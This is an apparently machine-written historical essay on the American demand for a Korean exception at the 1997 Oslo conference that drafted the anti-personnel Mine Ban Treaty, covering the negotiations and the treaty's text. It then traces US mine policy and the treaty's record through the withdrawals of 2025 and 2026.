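# The US demand for a Korean exception at the 1997 Oslo mine-ban talks, and its lesson for AI treaties

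## The campaign to ban mines and the American case for mines in Korea

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Treaty, bans its members from using, developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. About 90 states agreed on its text at a conference in Oslo in September 1997. The United States asked for an exception allowing the continued use of mines in Korea, along with other changes. The conference refused, and the United States did not sign. Diplomats and campaigners now cite the episode in arguments over autonomous weapons and AI, where states again have to choose between a strong treaty and one that the great powers will join.

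An anti-personnel mine is designed to explode when a person is present, comes near or touches it. It is cheap, nobody has to fire it, and the older types stay live for decades, so much of the harm to civilians comes after the fighting, when farmers go back to their fields and refugees try to go home. Nobody knew the scale precisely. The White House's *U.S. Policy on a Landmine Control Regime* (1994) estimated that there were 85 million mines in 62 countries and 800 casualties a month. By May 1996, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1996) put the figures at 100 million mines, 64 countries and more than 25,000 casualties a year. The casualty estimate had more than doubled in twenty months, probably because the data were poor. Even so, mines had plainly done terrible harm in some countries. Karl Inderfurth, a US diplomat at the United Nations, recalled that one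 Cambodian in 236 was a mine victim, in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections.

General Joseph Ralston, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed armies' reasons for keeping mines in the White House's *Press Briefing by Secretary of State Warren Christopher* (1996). Mines slow an attacker until reinforcements arrive, can guard a flank in place of a battalion, and hold up enemy movement behind the lines. They also keep foot soldiers from approaching anti-tank mines and blowing them up. Ralston distinguished "dumb" mines, which lie in the ground for years, from "smart" ones, which destroy themselves within hours or days and in any case go dead within 90 days, when the battery runs out. That distinction shaped American policy throughout the 1990s.

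### Limits in Geneva, a ban in Ottawa

Before 1996, the main international rules on mines were in a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). CCW members decide by consensus, so one objecting state can block a decision. When the members finished reviewing the protocol on 3 May 1996, more than 40 states already favored a total ban, but the members could adopt only what all of them would accept. The amended protocol required states to make all anti-personnel mines detectable and to keep the long-lived ones inside marked and monitored areas. It also limited self-destructing mines to 120 days of active life and extended the rules to civil wars.

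These were improvements, but they required little change from the strongest military in the talks. In *Landmines*, an article in the US Army War College's journal that defends the Korean mines at length, Troxell (2000) found the restrictions consistent with what American forces already did. Supporters of a ban were dismayed. In *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, Maslen and Herby (1998) blame the consensus method for the failure to go further. Both served in the delegation of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) at Oslo, so they write as insiders sympathetic to a ban.

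Canada responded by inviting the pro-ban states to a meeting in Ottawa on 3–5 October 1996. Fifty governments took full part, including the United States, and South Korea sent observers. At the closing session, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the governments in the room by appealing to all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The ICRC's president, the UN secretary-general and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations, backed him at once. The negotiations that followed, up to the signing in December 1997, are known as the Ottawa Process. They took place outside UN forums, with a deadline and no veto.

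Austria drafted the treaty and circulated a first version within weeks. It banned use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer, and gave states one year to destroy their stocks and five to clear their minefields. It kept the CCW's definition of an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. The ICRC disliked the word "primarily" because a state could say that a mine had some other primary purpose. After 111 governments discussed the text in Vienna in February 1997, Austria issued a second draft on 14 March. This draft dropped "primarily", extended the deadlines to three years for stocks and ten for minefields, and added the words "never under any circumstances" to the ban on use. In April, 121 states met in Bonn and disagreed about verification. Some wanted inspections like those in disarmament treaties, while others thought a clear humanitarian norm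 mattered more. A third draft was ready by 14 May, according to *Adoption of the Convention*, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's own history of the treaty.

The closing articles of these drafts mattered as much as the ban. A state that signs a treaty declares that it intends to join, and it binds itself by ratifying, usually after its legislature has approved. A treaty becomes binding on the date it enters into force, which Austria proposed to set at six months after the fortieth ratification. A reservation is a state's declaration, on joining, that it does not accept a particular provision. Austria's text prohibited all reservations from the first draft on, so a government that wanted different rules for Korea had to get an exception written into the treaty, because it could not sign first and opt out later.

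In late June more than 150 states met in Brussels, and 97 of them signed the Brussels Declaration, which forwarded the third Austrian draft to Oslo and listed a comprehensive ban first among the treaty's essential elements. Norway, as host of the Oslo conference, then drew up the rules of procedure. Only states that had formally supported the declaration, and therefore a comprehensive ban, could vote, and the rest would attend as observers. If consensus proved impossible, a two-thirds majority would decide, so no single state could block the treaty.

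### Washington's route to Oslo

The United States could fairly claim to have started the push for a ban. It stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, and on 26 September 1994 President Clinton called at the UN General Assembly for their eventual elimination. Inderfurth recalled that no US president had done so before, and that a British colleague had earlier dismissed the idea as a "gimmick".

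Clinton's policy of 16 May 1996 went further. The United States would seek a worldwide agreement to ban the mines as soon as possible. It would stop using dumb mines at once and, by the end of 1999, dismantle those it did not need for training or for Korea. It kept the option of using smart mines until an international agreement took effect. On the Korean peninsula, it would protect its right to use mines until it had alternatives or the risk of aggression ended. When a reporter asked whether that reservation undercut the appeal to other countries, Secretary of State Warren Christopher said it did not, because Korea was a UN commitment and probably the most dangerous border in the world.

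After Axworthy issued his challenge, the US administration decided on 17 January 1997 to seek a ban instead through the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating body in Geneva that had produced the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Conference also decides by consensus, but its members included Russia and China, which were both large mine producers and disliked the Canadian initiative. A ban without them would leave much of the world's production untouched. This argument was reasonable, but it depended on the Conference making progress, and after six months the Conference had not even put mines on its agenda. On 14 August its special coordinator for mines, the Australian ambassador John Campbell, said the Conference would wait until the outcome of the Ottawa Process was clear.

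Four days later the White House announced that the United States would negotiate at Oslo. Leklem's *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty* reported that it would ask for several changes, including the exception for Korea and a narrower definition that would spare some American anti-tank systems containing anti-personnel mines. The second request was awkward because Secretary of Defense William Perry had said in May 1996 that the United States was prepared to give up smart mines as part of an international agreement. In a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Decision to Join Ottawa Process on Landmines* (1997), UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan welcomed the decision and hoped for a "truly comprehensive ban". Campaigners worried that one country's exemption would encourage others to ask for their own.

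### The military argument over Korea

The American case rested mainly on geography. Seoul, with more than 10 million people, lies 27 miles from the demilitarized zone that has divided the two Koreas since the 1953 armistice. According to the White House's *U.S. Requirements for Landmines in Korea* (1997), nearly a million North Korean troops were on the other side and could attack with little warning. The South Korean army and 37,000 American troops faced them, and a US general led the UN command. South Korean soldiers watched the existing minefields, which had fences and signs, and the White House held that these minefields posed no threat to local civilians. The allies would lay more mines if war came.

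Perry had explained in May 1996 that the war plan needed almost a million mines to hold up a massed infantry attack until American air power could take full effect. Without them, he said, North Korea would probably overrun Seoul before the allies could turn back the invasion, and hundreds of thousands of civilians might die.

The US government was giving up dumb mines everywhere else but wanted to keep them in Korea. *Peacemakers Along the DMZ* (Marin and Litzelman 2002), written by two US officers serving there, argues that smart mines could not replace them. The command expected one to three days of clear warning, which was too little time to lay the minefields, so the mines had to be in the ground already and stay live. Smart mines are delivered by artillery and aircraft, which would have more urgent work in the first hours. Even on flat land, 5 to 15 percent of smart mines come to rest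 on edge and do not work, and Korea is steep, snowy in winter and muddy in the monsoon.

On 3 April 1996 fifteen retired officers published an open letter to Clinton in the *New York Times*, calling anti-personnel mines "not essential" and a ban militarily responsible. The signers included Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander in the 1991 Gulf War; David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs; and James Hollingsworth, who had commanded US forces in South Korea from 1973 to 1976. Jones's signature is weaker evidence against the Korean exception than the others. Six weeks later he attended the White House briefing, where Perry told reporters that Jones supported the new policy, which included the exception.

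In July 1997 Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation published *In Its Own Words* (1997), which drew on fifteen volumes of the Army's own studies from 1972. The release announcing it, Human Rights Watch's *Retired Generals Renew Call for Total Antipersonnel Mine Ban* (1997), reported that in the Korean War American defensive minefields had caused more US Army mine casualties than the enemy's mines had, and that the enemy had obtained 100,000 mines from one shipment of 120,000. Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, had said in 1993 that he knew of no case in that war where American mines truly channeled the enemy. All this is good evidence that mines endanger the side that lays them, but weaker evidence about the 1990s, because the troops of 1950 were retreating through unmarked minefields across a moving front, while the barrier south of the DMZ was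 fixed and mapped.

Hollingsworth's objection of August 1997 dealt more directly with the actual war plan. Human Rights Watch's *Clinton's Landmine Legacy* (2000) quotes him as saying that the mines' usefulness to US forces in Korea was "minimal" and was partly offset by the difficulty they caused for the Americans' own mobile style of war. He expected a mechanized assault, which American weapons could destroy well north of Seoul. Anti-personnel mines do little against soldiers in armored vehicles. Troxell replied that Hollingsworth was imagining the wrong war, because the narrow valleys would force North Korea to send infantry first, on foot and behind a huge artillery barrage, to open the way for the tanks. North Korean armor had broken through in 1950 because nobody had prepared defenses against it.

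Much of the dispute depends on which of them was right about the opening attack. Outsiders could not check, because the Pentagon relied on war games whose assumptions it never published. One of these, a computer simulation called Janus, predicted tens of thousands of extra allied casualties without mines. According to The Irish Times' *Unintended casualties of Korea's killing*, Hollingsworth said the simulation used faulty data and left out the possibility that disciplined North Korean troops would walk through the minefields and accept the losses.

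Serving commanders and other retired ones answered the critics in the summer of 1997, though mostly on a different point. They opposed a Senate bill to stop money for new deployments of anti-personnel mines from 2000. *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land* (Kozaryn, 1997) reports letters against the bill from Secretary of Defense William Cohen, from the Joint Chiefs with nine regional and functional commanders, and from 24 retired four-star generals. The retired generals cited studies in which losing self-destructing mines raised US and allied casualties by as much as 35 percent. That argument supports self-destructing mines anywhere in the world and does not answer Hollingsworth's doubts about Korea.

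The claim that the Korean fields did not threaten civilians was also too strong. Late in 1997, *The Irish Times* reported that South Korea's defense ministry had counted 35 people killed and 43 injured by mines in five years, and a guide at the DMZ said 29 of them were civilians. Floods and landslides had carried mines out of the mapped fields. Marin and Litzelman concluded in their article that the mines had caused no casualties, but the same article mentions 155 since 1990. Still, about 16 casualties a year was far fewer than in Cambodia or Angola, and the defenders of the exception were right that Korea was not the humanitarian emergency the treaty was meant to end.

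### Whose mines they were

South Korean forces, not American ones, had laid most of the minefields, though some dated from the Korean War. The South Korean army marked and repaired the fields. Human Rights Watch (2001) put the number of mines in and near the DMZ at more than a million, all under South Korean control. A US official likewise said in 2022 that the United States maintained no minefields there, as IndepthNews' *The US Declares an Exception to Its New Policy* reported.

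The United States did own a reserve of 1.2 million dumb mines for a future Korean war. According to Army figures that Human Rights Watch obtained through a freedom-of-information request, about 45 percent of the mines were in depots in the continental United States. Another 50 percent were in Korea but were meant for South Korean troops, who would receive them when fighting began. Only 5 percent, about 60,000 mines, were for immediate use by American soldiers. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch argued that mines in American warehouses could hardly be needed to stop a surprise attack. His argument is fair for the 45 percent, but it does not apply to the half that was already in Korea.

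South Korea was not going to join the treaty. When Clinton declined to sign in September 1997, a senior official in Seoul defended the mines as a "powerful deterrent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*. An American signature would therefore have left the minefields along the DMZ in place, but it would have applied to the American reserve of mines and the plan to hand over half of it. It might also have restricted what US officers could do in a joint defense built around South Korean mines, because the treaty forbids its members to help anyone do what it bans.

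## The Oslo conference, September 1997

The Oslo conference opened on Monday 1 September 1997, the day after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) gives the fullest contemporary account. Ninety states participated fully and 32 sent observers. Delegates elected Jacob Selebi, South Africa's ambassador in Geneva, to preside. Delegations submitted at least 57 amendments to the Austrian draft. Those submitted on the first day included the American amendments on Korea and on mixed systems.

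### The American proposals

The US proposal covered Korea without naming it. According to Maslen and Herby, it would have lifted the treaty's general obligations for "activities in support of a United Nations command or its successor", if a member state taking part in the command carried them out in a place where a UN command had concluded a military armistice. The exception applied to a small area but permitted a great deal there. American forces could have stockpiled mines, laid them, given them to South Korean troops and helped those troops use them. The wording set no end date. Delegates argued over the proposal at length, inside and outside the hall, and rejected it.

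The United States proposed an amendment on mixed systems, its munitions that scatter anti-tank mines together with anti-personnel mines to protect them. The draft treaty allowed anti-tank mines with an anti-handling device, which explodes when somebody tampers with the mine, if the device was part of the mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. The United States wanted to add "or near", which would have kept three American anti-tank systems outside the ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*.

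The White House's *Fact Sheet* (1997) accordingly called the scattered anti-personnel mines "anti-handling devices". Velin quotes a negotiator who compared the idea to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The mines lay around the anti-tank mines to keep foot soldiers from clearing a path, and they destroyed themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Of 32,000 that the Americans had tested, only one self-destructed late, by an hour. This was a good argument that the weapons posed little danger to civilians, but the word "near" had no obvious limit, so any government could have laid ordinary mines beside an anti-tank mine and called them anti-handling devices.

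Norway and Australia also sought exemptions in the definition of an anti-personnel mine. Norway, the host, proposed exempting anti-vehicle mines "equipped with anti-personnel mines", and Australia wanted to exempt mines whose effects could be limited to combatants. The conference adopted neither proposal. It also rejected an American exemption for mines that a member had on its territory but did not own or possess, which would have let an ally join the treaty and continue hosting American stocks.

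The United States also wanted more time, through either a higher threshold for entry into force or a nine-year deferral period. A higher threshold would have delayed the treaty for every country, including those most eager to start. The threshold stayed at 40 ratifications. Some other governments also thought this was too few for a step that affected their security, while the ICRC thought fewer would be enough and pointed out that the 1949 Geneva Conventions had taken effect after two.

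Reporters described the deferral differently. The Independent's *US offers compromise on global landmine ban* (1997) reported that any country could choose to delay the ban on laying new mines for nine years from signature. Cloud, in *Clinton Spurns Global Ban On Land Mines*, counted the nine years from ratification and added the ten years the treaty allowed for clearance, for a total of 19. The first version is probably right, because nine years from 1997 is 2006, the date Clinton later gave for the period under negotiation. Even by Cloud's count, the 19 years would have applied only to mines already in the ground.

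The United States wanted a right to withdraw from the treaty if attacked. Austria's first draft had offered something similar, allowing a state to leave on 90 days' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. Other governments objected that a state would most want to leave during a war, when the rules mattered most. Mexico proposed that a withdrawal should have no effect while a conflict lasted. The American proposal would have let US forces in Korea start laying mines soon after a North Korean invasion, so the treaty would have restrained them mainly in peacetime.

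Unlike the other requests, the one for stronger verification would have made the treaty stricter. The main dispute over verification was between Germany, which wanted something like real inspections, and Mexico, which at first wanted none. Under their compromise, members can ask one another for explanations, and a majority of those voting can send a fact-finding mission for up to 14 days, on 72 hours' notice.

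### Why the number of demands varies

Garamone (1997), in *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban*, a Pentagon news story, lists two American requests, a transition period and protection for anti-tank mines. Clinton named the same two on 17 September, after his negotiators had merged the Korean exception into the request for a transition period. The Arms Control Association lists Korea, the definition and better transparency as the three requests in the opening position. Velin lists the anti-tank systems, Korea, and withdrawal in case of attack as the three points that Washington refused to concede.

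Holly Burkhalter of the US Campaign to Ban Landmines, writing for the Institute for Policy Studies, lists five US amendments that would have weakened the treaty: the Korean exception, the mixed systems, the nine-year delay, an opt-out clause and a right to sign with reservations. She leaves out verification because it would not have weakened the treaty.

Several of these devices could have kept American mines in Korea, but each would have affected the treaty differently. An exception would have permanently exempted one named kind of place from the ban, with the agreement of all members. A deferral would have been available to any member, and the full ban would have followed. Late entry into force would have left every state free to use mines until enough others had ratified. A reservation would have let the United States join and declare, without anyone's agreement, that the ban did not apply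 in Korea, and any other government could have done the same for its own border.

### The last week

On Thursday 11 September the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton. The Independent's *Chretien in plea to US over landmines ban* (1997) quotes his spokeswoman as saying he called because the coming week was the last chance to change the text, and from the following Friday governments could only accept or reject it. Velin describes a late-night call, perhaps the same one, about dropping every American demand except a long deferral. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and the strictest governments denounced the idea.

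Over the weekend of 13–14 September, US officials dropped their demand for a permanent exception in Korea and told their allies that the United States could sign if it had nine more years to use mines there. They still wanted an allowance for the anti-tank systems and a withdrawal clause, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 15 September, 1997* (1997). *The New York Times* called this a major change in policy, while a State Department spokesman called it only "a negotiating change". Both descriptions were fair, because the United States had accepted for the first time that its right to use mines in Korea would end on a fixed date, but had given up nothing there before 2006. Even this offer had strained relations between the White House and the armed services, according to The Irish Times' *US refuses to sign landmine ban treaty*.

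The conference had been open to some delay. The Independent reported that negotiators had discussed a two-year phase-in. Maslen and Herby write that delegates considered a transition period open to every state, but the United States did not think it would be enough to let it join early, and the idea was dropped. If this was the two-year proposal, as seems likely, the final disagreement was partly about seven more years of delay.

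The plenary met at noon on Tuesday 16 September. The ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines* (1997) records that the United States proposed a 24-hour suspension for more consultations and that the plenary agreed. Clinton had telephoned Nelson Mandela and Chrétien to seek a compromise. At noon on Wednesday the chief American delegate, Eric Newsom, told the conference that the "strongest efforts" had failed. Cornwell (1997) reported in *War* that the delegates approved the treaty by acclamation within minutes. The United States withdrew, and Clinton announced in Washington the same day that he would not sign. The conference formally adopted the text on the morning of Thursday 18 September and closed a day early.

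### The two-thirds rule

The United States had accepted the rules under which it lost, because the conference adopted them by consensus on the opening day. Norway had modeled them on the rules used to negotiate the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions.

If all 90 participants voted, an amendment needed 60 votes for a two-thirds majority, so 31 states could block it. Velin says the African states made up about a third of the participants and could together deny the Americans that majority, but she lists only 26. If everyone voted, those 26 would have needed about five allies, which they could easily have found among Austria, Canada and the other governments leading the process. If abstentions did not count, as is usual at such conferences, the 26 could have blocked an amendment without allies if at least 13 other states abstained.

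The two-thirds rule applied to the treaty as well as to the amendments, so 31 opponents could also have blocked the ban. The United States had far fewer allies than that. The countries most likely to join it, among them Russia, India, Pakistan, Turkey, Greece, Finland and South Korea, were only observers and had no vote because they had not supported the Brussels Declaration. Requiring states to support the declaration before they could vote probably mattered at least as much as the two-thirds threshold.

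The conference never voted. Selebi and the delegates he had asked to lead smaller groups judged which position most delegations held and moved on. One participant told Velin that they could announce where "the majority of the views" lay without needing consensus. So nobody recorded how each country would have voted on the American proposals. Velin believes the United States left because it knew it would lose.

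### The text that survived

The articles that mattered most to the American requests read as follows in outline.

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | Members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do so. They must destroy the mines they have. |
| 2 | An anti-personnel mine is one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to injure or kill. Anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices fall outside the definition. |
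| 4 | Each member destroys its stocks within four years of the treaty's entry into force for that member, including stocks it does not own but has under its jurisdiction or control. |
| 5 | Each member clears its mined areas within ten years. The other members can grant extensions of up to ten years at a time, by majority vote. |
| 17 | The treaty enters into force on the first day of the sixth month after the month of the fortieth ratification. |
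| 19 | No article is open to reservations. |
| 20 | The treaty has no end date. A member may leave on six months' notice, giving its reasons, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months are up, it cannot leave until the conflict ends. |

The treaty itself allowed long delays. A member could keep its stockpiled mines for four years, a compromise between the three in the draft and the much longer periods that Chile, Spain and Finland wanted. It could leave mines already in the ground for ten years or more. Article 3 also let it keep a small number of mines for training in mine clearance. But it could not lay new mines after the treaty took effect for it, and the American war plan for Korea depended on laying them.

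Article 19 resembled an article in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It remained unchanged through every round after Austria's first draft, although several states at Oslo tried to add an exception for armed conflict or delete the article.

### The arguments

Clinton gave his reasons in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997). He wanted enough time to find alternatives to the mines that protected American troops, and the right to keep American anti-tank systems, and he treated both as requirements. He said US forces had responsibilities around the world that other countries' forces did not, and that in Korea they were serving under a UN mandate. He would not expose them to "unacceptable risks". He ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives by 2003, or by 2006 for Korea, and left the Oslo offer open.

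His complaint about anti-tank mines had some force. The treaty allowed other countries' systems and banned the self-destructing American ones. Burkhalter replied by pointing to a real difference. The treaty allows an anti-handling device only if it goes off when somebody deliberately disturbs the mine, whereas an American anti-personnel mine could kill anyone who walked into it. But about three years after Oslo, she acknowledged that the signatories had still not settled what counted as a deliberate act, so it was unclear how much safer some permitted devices were.

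Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, replied that the pro-ban states "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation. He wanted a new norm, with "no exceptions and no loopholes". Selebi objected to the attention the Americans were getting. He told reporters that CNN treated the world "as if it has one capital", when the treaty mattered to a hundred countries, many of which had mines in the ground.

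Delegates also feared, with reason, that one concession would lead to others. Venezuela wanted a right to use mines when its security was seriously threatened, and Kuwait complained at the end of the conference that the text did not deal with the security of nations that needed it. An exception written for a UN command would not have helped either country, but it would have made their requests harder to refuse. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that the drafters were also reluctant to spare an expensive weapon made mainly by the United States while banning the cheap ones that poor countries could make.

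According to Velin, delegates also argued in the corridors that weakening the text for the United States was pointless because it would not bring in Russia or China, neither of which would sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future. They were probably right about Russia, since nothing in the American package would have met the objections in its closing statement. Russia called the treaty an obstacle to a global ban, complained that it ignored the interests of states outside the talks, and asked to move the subject to the Conference on Disarmament, where Russia had a veto.

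Still, "pointless" went too far, because the United States was a major military power with a large stockpile, and its signature would have mattered even if no other country followed. One diplomat told Cornwell that a treaty that included the Americans would "obviously be a much stronger treaty". The better argument against the concessions was that they would have weakened the rules for all the states ready to accept those rules.

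Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the American demands. Japan did not get the grace period it wanted for itself, but it did get a verification process. It raised no objection to the final text but would not yet say whether it would sign. Its foreign minister, Keizo Obuchi, saw a contradiction in paying to clear mines in Cambodia while rejecting the treaty.

The Australian foreign minister, Alexander Downer, was the most openly doubtful. He welcomed the text and took some credit for its definitions and verification, but said that major producers and users would have "nothing to do with" the treaty. Australia would decide later whether to sign, and would redouble its efforts in the Conference on Disarmament, where those countries were members. He was right about the producers and users, but the Conference was a weak alternative because it was still deadlocked over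 mines. Selebi was more hopeful about the Americans, and The Irish Times reported that he expected them to join within a few years.

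## The treaty without the United States, 1997 to 2026

The United States has never joined the treaty, though Selebi had expected it to do so within a few years. Most other governments have joined it. In early December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. By late 2025 it had 166 members, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' yearly survey, *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). They included Australia and Japan, which had hesitated at Oslo, and Finland, Greece and Turkey, which had only observed there. Five members have since left and Lebanon has joined, so the total is now 162. Roughly half of the world's people live in countries outside the treaty, including China, India, Russia, Pakistan and the United States.

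The treaty's clearest result is the destruction of stockpiled mines. Ninety-four members have finished destroying theirs, more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still hold mines. Clearing minefields has gone more slowly. The treaty allows ten years before extensions, but of the 32 members that still had clearance deadlines to meet in 2025, 26 had been working for 20 years or more. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that 163 square kilometers were cleared and 115,000 anti-personnel mines were destroyed in 2025.

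The casualty figures are harder to interpret because the Pentagon's 1996 figure of more than 25,000 a year was an estimate, while the campaign's count covers recorded cases, including those from other unexploded ordnance. Comparing the two would exaggerate the treaty's effect. Recorded casualties fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, and since then they have risen and fallen with the wars. The count was 6,279 for 2024 and 6,929 for 2025, the highest since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 2025 figures of 1,891 for Myanmar and 1,602 for Syria, so just over half of that year's casualties were in two countries that never joined the treaty. Improvised mines, which armed groups often make themselves, caused 2,077 casualties in 2024. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020.

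Several governments outside the treaty still lay mines. Myanmar's army has done so every year since the campaign began its surveys in 1999. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since February 2022, and Iran and North Korea have laid them along their borders. Twelve countries outside the treaty produce anti-personnel mines or have not promised to stop, and South Korea is one of the four that appear to be actively making or developing them.

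### American policy after Oslo

After Oslo, Clinton set a goal of ending US use of anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003 and signing the treaty by 2006, if the United States could find alternatives that kept its troops as safe and as effective. On his last full day in office, Clinton (2001), in *Statement on Landmines*, reported that the government had budgeted $970 million for the search and destroyed more than 3.3 million dumb mines, most of its stock. But he left decisions on two proposed replacement systems, along with the 2006 goal, to his successor.

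In February 2004 George W. Bush's administration dropped the goal of joining the treaty. It would keep self-destructing mines indefinitely, for use anywhere, and give up "persistent" mines, the new official name for dumb ones, after 2010. The 2010 deadline also covered Korea, where American officers had argued that smart mines could not do the job of dumb ones. So seven years after the Oslo talks, the United States set a date for giving up the mines it had fought hardest to keep. South Korea's own minefields stayed in place, which probably made the decision easier.

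Barack Obama's administration moved back toward the treaty. On 27 June 2014, after a five-year review, it said that the United States would no longer produce or acquire anti-personnel mines and was looking for a way to join eventually, as Just Security reported. Later that year it promised not to use them outside Korea and to destroy the stocks it did not need there.

*The Korean Exception and the Mine Ban Treaty* (Burke 2016) gives the two concerns behind the exception. If war came, American officers would command South Korean troops, and the treaty would forbid the officers to help those troops with mines. The US military also thought it might need to use mines itself against an invasion. Burke, who directed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, was arguing against the exception. But the first concern was serious, because it would have remained even if the United States had destroyed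 all its mines.

In January 2020 Donald Trump cancelled the policy limiting American use of anti-personnel mines to Korea. The White House said the limit could put American forces at a "severe disadvantage" in a conflict. Commanders could again plan to use mines anywhere, although the Department of Defense kept the ban on persistent ones. In June 2022 Joe Biden restored the earlier policy, including the exception for Korea. The United States again promised not to produce or export anti-personnel mines and, outside the Korean context, not to help anyone do what the treaty bans.

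On 20 November 2024 Biden's own administration announced that it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and twelve days later it announced a second shipment. Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin said the Ukrainians needed things that could slow the Russian advance (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). Officials called the decision a limited exception. Ukraine was a member of the treaty, so the United States was helping a member break it.

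The policy apparently in force today dates from 2 December 2025. In a memorandum from the Department of War (2025), the Pentagon's new name, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Trump had rescinded Biden's policy and set interim rules. These permit mines that destroy themselves within 30 days, with no geographic limits, and let regional commanders approve their use in major conflicts or other exceptional circumstances. The ban on persistent mines remains. The services may dismantle only mines that are unsafe or do not work. Hegseth ordered a review within 90 days, but the department does not appear to have published a final policy by early December 2026. The freedom to use mines that Washington once wanted in Korea now applies everywhere, so Korea no longer has a special place in American mine policy.

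American forces may already have used that freedom. In March 2026 Iranian state media showed mines that three experts cited by the investigative group Bellingcat believed were American anti-tank mines. They come from Gator, a system that can also scatter anti-personnel mines. US Central Command declined to comment to CBS News. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked whether anti-personnel mines had been dropped as well. If they were, this was probably the first large-scale American use of them since the 1991 Gulf War.

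### Whether the treaty changed countries that stayed out

Supporters of the treaty argue that it made mines disreputable, so that even governments outside it changed their conduct. Burke made this case in 2016, when the United States had used only one anti-personnel munition since 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002. It had stopped exporting mines in 1992 and produced none since 1997. Its stock had fallen from more than 10 million in 2002 to about 3 million in 2014. Russia declared in 2010 that it had destroyed 10 million mines. China said in 2014 that it held 5 million, whereas campaigners had previously reported 110 million. South Korea had also stopped exports, and said it had laid no new mines for many years.

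Some of this evidence is weak. The United States ended its exports and its large-scale use before anyone proposed the treaty. Clinton dated the end of production to 1993, earlier than Burke did, and said the military simply had enough mines. The Chinese figures come from an outside estimate and a government statement, so part of the fall may be a correction. Russia's case weakens the evidence most, because Russia destroyed 10 million mines and still had plenty to lay across Ukraine.

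The American record after 1997 supports Burke better. US forces fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq under policies that allowed smart mines, but they used only one munition. They had overwhelming firepower and seldom faced massed infantry, which explains much of the restraint. It doesn't explain why Obama's 2014 policy and Biden's 2022 policy followed the treaty's bans so closely when nobody required it. Obama's officials said they wanted to bring American practice closer to the "global humanitarian movement" against mines, and the treaty probably influenced both administrations. But a later president could cancel either policy without asking Congress or giving other countries notice.

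A more skeptical reading holds that the treaty bound mainly the states that could do without mines. Many of the countries that expect a land war, including India, Pakistan and the two Koreas, never joined. The United States came closest to the treaty when it saw little use for mines, and moved away again when Russian infantry was advancing in Ukraine. This reading fits much of the evidence but does not explain why Finland, Poland and Ukraine joined despite bordering Russia. Membership also changed how armies planned. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces wrote that mines were not a "critical and necessary capability" and that the forces had adapted to the restrictions. The skeptics' case became stronger in 2025, when five of Russia's neighbors decided to leave.

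### The withdrawals and Ukraine's suspension

On 18 March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from the treaty. They said the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in weapons. Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that his country also intended to withdraw, though he said it faced no immediate military threat.

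In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving the treaty. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that more efficient weapons existed, that mines did little against mechanized infantry, and that troops would have to watch the minefields day and night. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without withdrawing. Both commanders spoke well after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, so the invasion alone cannot explain why their governments changed course within months.

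The three Baltic states gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to the UN notifications that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines cites. The whole ban therefore ceased to apply to the Baltic states on 27 December 2025, to Finland on 10 January 2026 and to Poland on 20 February 2026. SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons* swaps the Finnish and Polish dates. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines. The treaty once covered every NATO member except the United States, and now covers 26 of the 32.

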